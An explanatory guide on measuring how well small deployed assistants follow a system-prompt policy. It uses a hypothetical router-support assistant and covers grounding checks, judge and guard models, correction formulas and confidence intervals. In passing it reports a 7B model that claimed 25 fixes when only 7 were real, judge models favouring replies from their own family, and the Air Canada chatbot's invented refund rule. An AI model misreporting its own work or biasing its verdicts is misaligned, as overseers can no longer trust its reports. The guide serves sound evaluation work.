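Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, used this method on 35 open models. A program generated documents from a database of invented facts, so the correct answer to every question was known. Some questions asked about people or things that appear in none of the documents, or about details that a particular document leaves out, just as the router manual never mentions boats. The table gives results with about 32,000 tokens of documents, with each model at the temperature where its overall accuracy was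 highest.

| Model | Correct answers when one document contains the answer | Invented answers when the documents contain none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 82.8% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, updated version (2507) | 88.2% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.8% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.8% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, original version | 80.2% | 57.4% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 47.4% | 79.5% |
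| Llama 3.1 70B (not small) | 90.0% | 53.0% |
| GLM 4.5 (not small) | 97.7% | 1.9% |

Finding facts and saying when there are none seem to be separate abilities. The two 4B Qwen models found facts about equally well, but the original version invented answers more than twice as often as the other. Llama 3.1 70B was good at finding facts but still made up answers to over half of the unanswerable questions. A company that tested a model only on questions covered by the manual would miss these invented answers.

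These rates apply only to questions without an answer, and they depend on document length. At 128,000 tokens, the rate rose from 42.3% to 56.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 25.9% to 31.1% for the updated Qwen3 4B. It fell to 32.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, but that model's overall accuracy also fell by 10 points.

Lowering the temperature to zero isn't a reliable fix for invented answers. Roig compared four temperatures in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and a temperature above zero gave the lowest rate of invented answers in 48. That is close to an even split, so a developer should test several settings.

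Models also struggle with other kinds of unanswerable question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets covering false premises, missing details, questions nobody can answer and other cases. Larger Llama models did almost no better than Llama 3.1 8B. Extra training in reasoning made models worse by 24% on average, and a carefully written system prompt helped but did not solve the problem. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) introduced flaws into the supplied text, and even leading models correctly declined less than half the time when the task involved several documents.

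As with scope, the test also needs questions that the model should answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that AbstentionBench pairs these with unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues still mainly report recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, because the models they tested seldom declined answerable ones.

The router company can make such pairs from its own manual. It asks the assistant how to change the wireless channel, first with the full manual and then with every mention of channels deleted. The assistant should answer the first time and refer the customer to a person the second time. If the policy prescribes an exact sentence for referrals, code can count the referrals without a judge model. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* scored its model this way, by searching for a fixed phrase.

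### Rates for summaries

A model can invent material even when the source contains everything it needs. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detectors, has models summarise more than 7,700 articles using only the information in each article. Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. In the results published with the test, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, hallucinated in 3.3% of its summaries and Gemini 3 Pro in 13.6%.

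IBM's Granite 4 was close behind the best model on summaries, but the three Granite 4.0 models in Roig's test invented answers to between 43% and 79% of the questions that the documents couldn't answer. The two results may come from different versions of Granite, but the tasks also differ. A model can always base a summary on the article, but it may invent an answer when the documents don't contain one. The router assistant mostly answers questions, so a low rate of invention on summaries would be weak evidence that it follows its fifth rule.

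Vectara calculates a model's hallucination rate from only the articles the model summarises, and separately publishes the share of articles it summarised. A model that declined the 200 hardest of 1,000 articles and hallucinated in 40 of the remaining 800 summaries would have a rate of 5%. If it had also attempted those 200 and hallucinated in 60 of them, its rate would have been 10%.

### The refund rule that Air Canada did not have

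In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to the airline's "Bereavement travel" page, which said the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

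Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within the 90 days and did not get the refund. Air Canada argued that the correct information was available on the linked page. The tribunal found that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

A grounding check with the "Bereavement travel" page as its source could have caught the error. It would have split the reply into at least two claims: that Air Canada offers reduced bereavement fares, which the page supports, and that customers can apply for them after travelling, which the page contradicts. Since the reply linked to that page, the software could have found it easily.

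The other methods would have been less dependable. If the chatbot gave the same wording every time, ten answers would have formed a single cluster with an entropy of zero. A probe needs a language model's activations, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have used a language model at all, in which case a person wrote the 90-day rule. A test with only unanswerable questions would also have missed the error, because the page did answer the question. A test question about whether a customer could apply after a trip, with "no" as the expected answer, would have found it.

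Even the grounding check depends on which source it uses. If the chatbot drew on an internal document with an outdated 90-day rule, a check against that document would have passed the reply. Air Canada would then have had to compare the document with its website to find the error.

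## What can decide whether a reply broke the policy?

A grounding check covers only the router company's fourth rule, that the assistant may state only what the manual says. The other rules need other kinds of checks, each prone to different errors.

| Decider | What it can take into account | Common mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | The text of the reply, plus any fixed facts the developer supplies | Misreading lists and other structure, or taking a rule too literally |
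| Judge model | The rule, the conversation, the manual and the reply | Rejecting good replies, favouring its own model family, repeating other judges' errors |
| Guard model | The policy and a request or reply, while the product runs | Applying the categories it learned in training instead of the written policy |
| Human reader | Everything a judge model gets, and the router itself | Overlooking details, disagreeing with other readers |

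The assistant isn't in the table because its reports about its own work are unreliable. *Logical AI OS* (Yuan, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 7 billion parameters learned which of a user's requirements it had missed and tried to fix them. Of the 25 it reported as fixed, only 7 were.

The router company could divide its rules like this:

| Rule | Suitable decider |
| --- | --- |
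| 1. Only the company's own routers | A judge that reads the request and the reply |
| 2. No exclamation marks | Code |
| 2. Formal tone | Human readers for a sample, and a judge with a rubric for the rest |
| 3. Under 120 words | Code |
| 4. Only what the manual says | A grounding checker with the manual |
| 5. Refer the customer when the manual has no answer | A person who marks the unanswerable test questions in advance, then code that looks for the referral sentence |

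Checking the fifth rule means deciding both whether the reply makes a referral and whether the manual answers the question, because a referral is right only if the manual doesn't. In a prepared test, a person can check the manual once for each question and record the result. Real customers' questions have no such record, so a judge would have to search the manual each time.

### When the code is wrong

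Code gives the same verdict on the same reply every time, but that verdict can be wrong. Yuan wrote a checker for explicit requests in Chinese, such as a length or a number of items, and used it on replies from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Two AI models then audited a sample of its verdicts. For requests that depend on a reply's structure, the checker had reported 94 violations, of which the first auditor judged 30 correct. The same auditor found that the checker had measured the reply wrongly in 49 cases, for instance by failing to recognise a numbered list, and had misinterpreted the request in the other 15. The audit found no measurement errors in 60 verdicts that a request had been met.

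Correcting the checker changed the results for the same replies. The number of prompts on which the 7B model was judged to have followed every request rose from 186 to 209 out of 329 (57% to 64%). Yuan had also concluded in the report that repairing only the faulty part of a reply beat rewriting the whole reply, by a standard set in advance. With the corrected checker, the advantage no longer met that standard. The corrected checker was right on 173 of 176 audited items, compared with 114 before the corrections, but those items had guided the corrections and Yuan had no fresh set to test it on.

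Surface features such as length were mostly reliable, but even they need a definition. Yuan had to decide whether punctuation and polite remarks to the user count towards length. The router company would have to decide whether "Wi-Fi" is one word or two, and whether a standard greeting counts towards the 120 words. It should then read a sample of the replies that its code fails and a sample of those it passes.

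### Testing a judge on known answers

A judge's accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity here is the share of compliant replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of violating replies that it fails.

Canaverde and colleagues tested four candidate judges for SEQUOR, their benchmark of 50-turn conversations. They paired 500 rules with 500 questions and had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash write two answers for each pair, one meant to follow the rule and one meant to break it. The judge they chose, gpt-oss-120B, was right on 88.3% of the compliant answers and 98.8% of the violating ones. All four judges were better at spotting violations than at confirming compliance.

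The judge's accuracy on ordinary replies may differ from these figures. Deliberate violations are probably blatant, whereas a real assistant's violation might be a single casual phrase in a formal answer. Some answers meant to comply may also have broken the rule by accident. The researchers inspected only a subset, so a few of the judge's apparent errors could have been correct verdicts.

Mu and colleagues labeled 134 replies from RealGuardrails themselves, and their judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 94% of the labels and disagreed with about eight. They wrote a separate judge prompt for each system prompt to highlight its rules, and the router company could easily do the same. But the agreement figure doesn't show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient. If 94% of replies in a sample complied, a judge that passed everything would also score 94%.

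Rules that code can check are easier to test, because nobody has to label the replies. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), 12 models judged replies to IFEval, a benchmark of code-checkable instructions. The judges agreed with the code on 81% to 91% of verdicts. Gemma 3 4B reached 89% and Qwen 3 4B 85%, close to GPT-5's 91%. So a small judge can be nearly as good as a large one on simple rules, though code takes less compute than either and makes fewer mistakes on them.

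The small judges did worse on judgments that code can't make. On HealthBench, which scores medical conversations against written criteria, Gemma 3 4B matched the reference verdicts 71% of the time and Qwen 3 4B 77%. The larger models matched them 77% to 94% of the time, but the reference was a majority vote of five large judges, so several of these models were partly being compared with their own verdicts.

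### Rules on which judges disagree

Canaverde and colleagues included a rule in SEQUOR only if three judges gave the same verdict on at least 70 of 100 tasks. They give an instruction to write a creative response as an example of a rule that could fail this test. When judges disagree that often, a low score might come from the choice of judge rather than the model under test.

Some rules about tone survived the filter, including one that requires snarky replies and one that requires an academic style. A reader can recognise either style from almost any sentence. The router assistant's formal tone is less distinctive, because most of its replies will be polite and neutral anyway and the verdict will often depend on one or two conversational phrases. SEQUOR's figures of 88.3% and 98.8% therefore may not apply to this tone rule. The company could run the same filter on 100 of its assistant's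 replies. If the judges often disagreed, it should make the rule more specific, for example by banning contractions, before looking for a better judge.

Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several judges with human ratings on seven datasets that use graded scales, for example to rate the quality of an essay. On every dataset, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The judges may share a mistake, or a convention that the human raters didn't use, such as giving lower marks for small errors.

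Human readers don't always agree either. On the six datasets with several raters, one person's rating matched the rounded average of the others' only 51% to 73% of the time. Pass-or-fail decisions should be easier than choosing a level on a scale, but to have a correct answer to compare the judge with, the company still needs at least two readers for the tone rule and a way to settle their disagreements.

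### Correcting a measured rate

Even a fairly accurate judge can give a misleading adherence rate. A judge passes some replies that comply and some that don't, so

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the router assistant complies in 95% of replies, and the judge has the error rates of gpt-oss-120B on SEQUOR. Then

measured rate = 0.95 × 0.883 + 0.05 × 0.012 = 0.839

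The company would see a score of about 84% and might conclude that one reply in six breaks the policy, when only one in twenty does. Almost all of the difference comes from compliant replies that the judge rejected.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the calculation with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

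true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.839 + 0.988 − 1) / (0.883 + 0.988 − 1) = 0.827 / 0.871, or 95%.

The uncorrected score can also be too high. Lee and colleagues give the example of a lenient judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. It would score an assistant that complies half the time at 60%, and one that complies 95% of the time at 87%. The measured difference would be 27 points when the real one is 45, so a company that used this judge before and after changing its prompt would underestimate the improvement.

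The correction is accurate only if the two error rates are. If the judge's sensitivity on the router assistant's replies were 92% instead of 88.3%, the same measured score would mean a true rate of 91%. If it were 80%, the formula would give 105%, which is impossible, so the company would at least know that something was wrong. To estimate the error rates, people have to label some replies that the judge has also scored. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, narrowing the uncertainty to a range of 10 percentage points takes about 200 such replies, however many more the judge scores alone.

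Those labelled replies should come from the model under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark exam answers by two small models. The table gives the judges' sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is the divisor in the correction formula. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

| Judge and subject | Answers by Gemma 3 12B | Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
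| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large, mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B, mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large, biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen than for Gemma. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 also multiplies any error in the measured score by about eleven. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better model appear worse, with apparently high confidence. Marking exam answers is a different task from checking a policy, but the same problem could affect a company that compares two small models with one judge. SEQUOR's error rates come from replies by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, so they may not hold for a small model and would need checking first.

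### Most flags are wrong when violations are rare

Knowing the true rate doesn't identify the bad replies. Suppose 3% of the assistant's replies break the policy, and a judge catches 80% of violations but also flags 10% of good replies. Out of 1,000 replies:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Good replies | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

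Only 24 of the 121 flags, about one in five, are right. The correction formula would still recover the true adherence rate. The judge passes 87.9% of replies, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, so the rate is (0.879 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 97%. But the company can't use that rate to decide which of the 121 replies to block or which customers to contact.

Catching more violations hardly raises the share of flags that are right. A judge that caught all 30 violations but still flagged 10% of good replies would be right in 24% of its flags. If it still caught only 80% of violations but flagged just 1% of good replies, it would be right in about 71%. The SEQUOR judge catches almost every violation, but it also failed nearly 12% of compliant answers, so if 3% of replies were violations, only about 21% of its flags would be right.

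People could read all 121 flagged replies, which is much less work than reading 1,000, but they would miss the six violations that the judge passed. To estimate how many violations the judge misses, they also need to read a random sample of unflagged replies.

A second judge is cheaper than a person, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two judges had these error rates and erred independently, requiring both to flag a reply would cut the false alarms from 97 to about 10 and leave 19 of the 30 violations flagged. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of written verdicts, alongside three language-model judges and found that the judges' errors were far from independent. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. If a second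 judge repeated nine in ten of the first one's false alarms, 87 of the 97 would remain.

### Biases that change the verdict

Judge models tend to favour replies from their own model or its family. To measure this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that a reply had failed and counted how often the judge passed it anyway. On IFEval, the largest Qwen 3 model made this mistake 30% more often with its own replies than with those of unrelated models. The two 4B judges showed little bias there, at 3% and 6%. But on HealthBench, Gemma 3 4B scored its own replies almost 11 points higher than its general leniency would explain.

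The bias was stronger for criteria that describe something a reply should not do, and for criteria about communication. The router policy has both, in its prohibitions and its tone rule. If the assistant runs on Gemma, the company should therefore choose a judge from another family. A panel of five judges from different families reduced the bias on IFEval but didn't eliminate it.

Judges can also rely on a surface feature instead of the quality they are supposed to rate. In the 2026 paper *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, judges' ratings of a reply's verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with its length. The correlation was 0.44 for human raters, who presumably also considered whether a long reply needed its length. A company that wants short replies can count the words, but a judge's verbosity rating may not show whether a reply is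 padded.

A judge's verdict on one rule can also shift with the other rules it considers alongside it, even when the reply is the same, as *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes. This fits the earlier finding that judges reported fewer violations of a rule when they had 57 rules to check. Judging each rule separately avoids the problem but takes more requests, and on IFEval it slightly increased self-preference. The company should measure the judge's error rates with whichever arrangement it chooses.

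### Deciders small enough to run beside the model

A small classifier can detect off-topic requests. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built one on a text encoder with 33 million parameters. They had no real user data, so they used GPT-4o to generate over 2 million pairs of system prompts and user requests, half of them off-topic, and trained the classifier on a small part of these. On 17,201 other generated pairs, it caught 95% of off-topic requests, and 99% of the requests it flagged were off-topic. Each check took 27 milliseconds on a single data-centre GPU.

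The 99% figure depends on half the requests being off-topic. It implies that the classifier wrongly flags about 1% of legitimate requests. On a support page where only 5% of requests are off-topic, about 84% of the classifier's flags would be right, assuming real requests are as easy to classify as generated ones.

The classifier checks only requests, so it can't decide whether a reply broke the scope rule. It would flag a customer's tax question even if the assistant declined it. The researchers also cut each text to about 1,000 tokens, so the company should give the classifier its rules without the manual.

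General-purpose small models do much worse when the policy requires careful reading. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, March 2026) tested six models on 225 requests to a technology company's AI system. The policy had nine prohibitions, and each forbidden request broke exactly one. An answer was correct only if the model passed a permitted request or named the rule that a forbidden request broke. Each model's best accuracy across 13 ways of asking was between 33% and 55%. The table breaks down three of these results as percentages of all requests.

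| | gpt-oss-120B (not small) | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted, passed | 28.9% | 43.1% | 52.4% |
| Permitted, flagged | 24.4% | 10.2% | 0.9% |
| Forbidden, correct rule named | 26.2% | 10.2% | 0.9% |
| Forbidden, wrong rule or extra rules named | 16.9% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| Forbidden, passed | 3.6% | 32.4% | 44.0% |
| Accuracy | 55.1% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

The breakdown of results doesn't support Cisneros-Velarde's case for using the small models, which rests on their high accuracy. About 53% of the requests were permitted, so a program that passed every request would have matched the 1B model's accuracy. The 1B model came close to doing that, passing 44 of every 47 forbidden requests. The 120B model had nearly the same accuracy, but it passed fewer than one in twelve forbidden requests and flagged almost half of the permitted ones, so it would be very different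 to use.

Llama 3.1 8B's score depended heavily on how the question was asked. When asked plainly about each prohibition in turn, the model flagged every permitted request and scored zero. It scored 53.3% when asked instead whether a step-by-step plan for carrying out the request was associated with the forbidden action. Asking about each rule separately also creates more chances for a false alarm. With nine rules, a 10% false-alarm rate on each, and independent errors, 61% of permitted requests would get at least one flag.

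Guard models have training better suited to this task. Older ones check text against a fixed list of harms, such as violence. *LPG* (2026) describes newer guards that read a written policy each time they run, so a company can change a rule without retraining the guard. But the guard then has to find the relevant clause in a policy that may be long, and writing out its reasoning slows it down. *AdaGuard* (2026) introduces a guard that gives a verdict on each rule and can limit its written reasoning to the rules it predicts will be difficult.

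An unrelated guard with the same name comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Feng, Ding and colleagues (*AdaGuard*, 2026) trained it on policies with 1 to 100 rules to check records of what AI agents did. The 4B version was right on 89.3% of cases in the researchers' own test set but only 71.8% on another benchmark, DynaBench. A company's own policy is likely to be more like the second test, because the guard's developers won't have seen it.

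*SingGuard* (2026) also warns that a guard's verdicts may not follow a new policy placed in its prompt. It addresses this by training on the same content under different policies, with the correct verdict changing to match. The router company can test its guard in a similar way, by giving it a reply that explains how to reset a competitor's router, first with the real policy and then with a version that allows help with any brand. If the guard flags the reply both times, or neither time, its verdict doesn't depend on the scope rule.

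## How many tests does a claim of adherence need?

Once the router company can tell whether a reply broke the policy, it has to choose how many replies to check. Suppose it asks the assistant 100 questions and finds no violation. An assistant that breaks the policy in 1% of replies would pass all 100 tests more than a third of the time, so this result doesn't show that violations never happen.

It does limit how common they can be. If each test is independent and the assistant breaks the policy with probability *p*, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

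(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A model that passes 100 tests without a violation could still have a violation rate of about 3%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes 299 tests without a violation, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this bound in 1983.

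Kaur also shows that passing every test is weak evidence about rare failures. If a model passes all 520 tests, a failure rate of 1% becomes about 14 times less likely relative to a rate of 0.5%, but a rate of 0.1% becomes only 1.3 times less likely relative to 0.05%. Tests that better separate good assistants from bad ones help much more than additional easy tests. If a set of attacks would break a bad assistant 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, a single failed attempt makes the bad assistant nine times less likely relative to the good one.

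### When some tests fail

If the assistant passes 98 of 100 tests, the company needs a range of plausible adherence rates. The usual 95% interval relies on the normal approximation, which treats the measured rate as if it came from a bell curve:

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √[*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*]

Here *p̂* is the measured adherence rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends intervals of this kind for model evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using them with fewer than a few hundred questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell-curve approximation for large samples.

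With 98 passes, the formula gives an interval of 95.3% to 100.7%, which includes impossible rates. With 100 passes, *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) is zero and the interval has no width, which implies certainty that the assistant never fails. The intervals are also too narrow in less extreme cases. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Those simulations used true rates from 0 to 100%, and the intervals do worse near 100%. If the true rate is 97%, the normal interval from 100 tests contains it only about 80% of the time.

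Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. With *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The extra terms pull the centre towards 50% and keep the width above zero.

| Tests passed | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 96 of 100 | 92.2% to 99.8% | 90.2% to 98.4% |
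| 98 of 100 | 95.3% to 100.7% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% |
| 980 of 1,000 | 97.1% to 98.9% | 96.9% to 98.7% |

With 1,000 tests, the two methods nearly agree. When all of 100 tests pass, the Wilson interval allows a violation rate of up to 3.7%, slightly more than the 3/*n* bound of 3%, because a two-sided interval uses a stricter cutoff at each end. None of these intervals accounts for errors made by a judge model.

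### When tests are not independent

The company might instead run 50 conversations of eight turns and check all 400 replies. These replies aren't 400 independent tests, because a conversation that starts badly often continues badly. The design effect, a standard tool from survey sampling, measures how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

The design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of replies per conversation and *r* is the correlation between replies in the same conversation. With 8 replies per conversation and an *r* of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1, so 400 replies carry about as much information as 400/3.1, or 129, independent ones. If none of the 400 violated the policy, the upper bound on the violation rate would be roughly 3/129, or 2.3%, instead of the 3/400, or 0.75%, for independent replies.

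Making the conversations longer adds little. If *r* stays the same, 800 replies from 50 conversations of 16 turns are worth only about 145 independent replies, while 800 replies from 100 conversations of eight turns are worth about 258.

Test questions generated from the same template can also be related. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with school maths problems and a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Variants of one template had an *r* of about 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from only 10 templates, the standard deviation of the score was 9.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 when each problem came from a different template. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. If the router company wrote 40 templates and filled each with 10 router models, an *r* of 0.74 would mean that its 400 questions gave only as much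 information as about 52 independent ones.

The company has to estimate *r* from data because *r* varies widely. For programming tasks from the same software project, Qiu found an *r* of only about 0.04. The company can't estimate *r* from a clean result, which has no failures to cluster. Qiu proposes estimating it from earlier results or from a pilot with at least 15 templates, then multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the maths problems, this raised the share of intervals containing the true score to between 93% and 98%.

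With many groups, the company can estimate the uncertainty from the test itself. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related scores by multiplying their deviations from the mean together and adding the products to the usual variance. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. Bowyer and colleagues found that this method is less reliable with few groups.

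### Rates per turn and per conversation

If turns were independent, a model that followed its policy on 95% of turns would complete only about 66% (0.95⁸) of eight-turn conversations without a violation. To complete 95% of those conversations without a violation, it would have to follow the policy on about 99.4% of turns.

Correlation changes this figure too, because fewer conversations contain a violation when violations cluster. With 95% adherence per turn and an *r* of 0.3, the beta-binomial, a common model of clustering, gives 82% clean conversations. The company can't calculate one rate from the other without knowing how violations cluster, so it's simpler to count the clean conversations directly.

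Counting conversations gives a smaller sample, however. If 41 of 50 conversations are clean, the Wilson interval for the clean rate is 69% to 90%. Even if all 50 are clean, up to about 6% of conversations could still contain a violation.

Varshney and Yadav calculated confidence intervals for their scripted conversations by repeatedly drawing whole conversations at random from the test set. Llama 3.1 8B completed 27.5% of conversations without an error, with an interval of 22.5% to 33.3%. The width of that interval reflects the test's 240 conversations, not its 1,438 replies.

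### The same question on another run

A model may follow the policy on one run and break it on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small models on 876 harmful requests, each with five random seeds at several temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. The table shows how often the five replies to a request didn't all get the same label.

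| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Some of these changes came from the judge. For Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0, judge noise alone explains at least 9 of the 81 requests with mixed labels. The rates may also differ for off-topic requests, since the models had safety training for harmful ones.

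A few repetitions can't show that a particular question is safe. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures in three attempts, and a few pairs accounted for most of the failures. But three clean attempts at a question are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of up to 63%.

Repetition does make the overall adherence rate more precise, up to a point. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

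variance = [variance between questions + (average variance within a question)/*K*] / *n*

In Miller's example, the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Raising the number of answers per question (*K*) from one to four halves the variance of the average score, but no value of *K* can cut the variance by more than two thirds of its level at *K* = 1. Reducing it further requires more questions (a larger *n*).

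Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make results steadier. In the same example, temperature 0 turns a 60% chance of success into a certain pass and a 40% chance into a certain failure. The variance is then the same as with one answer per question at temperature 1, and repeating the questions no longer reduces it. The company should therefore test at the temperature its product uses.

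Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. This can change the reply when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one run, but "have" led by 0.01 percentage points on another. Once one token differs, the rest of the replies can diverge completely.

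Yuan and colleagues ran the same tests with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, which is how many requests the software handles together. At temperature 0 and the usual 16-bit precision, accuracy on three of the benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Calculating in 32 bits almost eliminated the variation. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, answers from commercial model services also vary at temperature 0. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines' explanation that batch size changes with the load on the server. The router assistant could therefore answer the same question differently at busy times.

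Small differences between runs can grow over a conversation. Varshney and Yadav tested the original Llama 3.1 8B on the same 300 scripted conversations in separate runs, without random sampling, and measured an error-free rate of 29.0% in one run and 25.0% in another. They therefore compared models only within the same run.

### The same request in other words

Customers also ask for the same thing in different ways. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a score called reliable@10 to measure the effect. The paper extended each of IFEval's 541 test cases to a group of ten prompts, and a model gets credit for a group only if it passes all ten.

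The ten prompts aren't all rephrasings. Each group contains the original prompt and nine variants:

- Three reword the request.
- Three add a compatible requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs.
- Three change the rule or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

A language model wrote the variants, and a second model that could see the scoring code checked them. The table compares reliable@10 with ordinary accuracy and with a score for passing the original prompt ten times in a row at temperature 1.

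| Model | Original prompt, once | Original prompt, ten times | All ten prompts (reliable@10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | not reported | 22.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (not small) | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

Every model did worse when the prompt was changed than when it was repeated, so running one wording ten times can't replace testing ten wordings. Rewording the prompt had a smaller effect than adding a requirement. Qwen3 8B passed the original and all three rewordings in 79.5% of groups, and the original and all three prompts with an added requirement in 72.8%. For Qwen3 0.6B, these figures were 41.4% and 33.3%.

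The benchmark puts its formatting rules in the user's message, so its scores aren't estimates of adherence to a policy in a system prompt. But the router company can copy the method by writing ten versions of each test question and reporting both the share of replies that pass and the share of questions for which all ten replies pass. For the second figure, *n* is the number of questions, so 50 questions with ten wordings each count as 50 tests.

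### Comparing two system prompts

Suppose the company wants to know whether adherence improves when the five rules come before the manual instead of after it. It runs both prompts on the same 200 questions, one reply each, with these invented results:

| | Rules first: pass | Rules first: fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual first: pass | 172 | 4 |
| Manual first: fail | 14 | 10 |

The adherence rate is 88% with the manual first and 93% with the rules first. If the company treated these as results from two unrelated sets of questions, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.7 to 10.7 points, so the company couldn't rule out that the change had no effect.

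Because both prompts were tested on the same questions, a paired test can compare them question by question. The 182 questions on which both prompts passed or both failed don't favour either prompt. If the prompts were equally good, each of the other 18 questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, would be 3.1%. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Miller's paired formula, which uses the difference in score on each question, gives an interval of 0.9 to 9.1 points for the gain. The change probably helped, though the gain could be very small.

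Pairing works because some questions are hard under both prompts, so the two scores rise and fall together. If the company tests whole conversations, it should pair conversations instead of single replies. It could also gain precision by running each question several times and comparing the averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in most paired comparisons of models, random variation in the answers adds more noise than the choice of questions.

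### Setting the pass mark before the test

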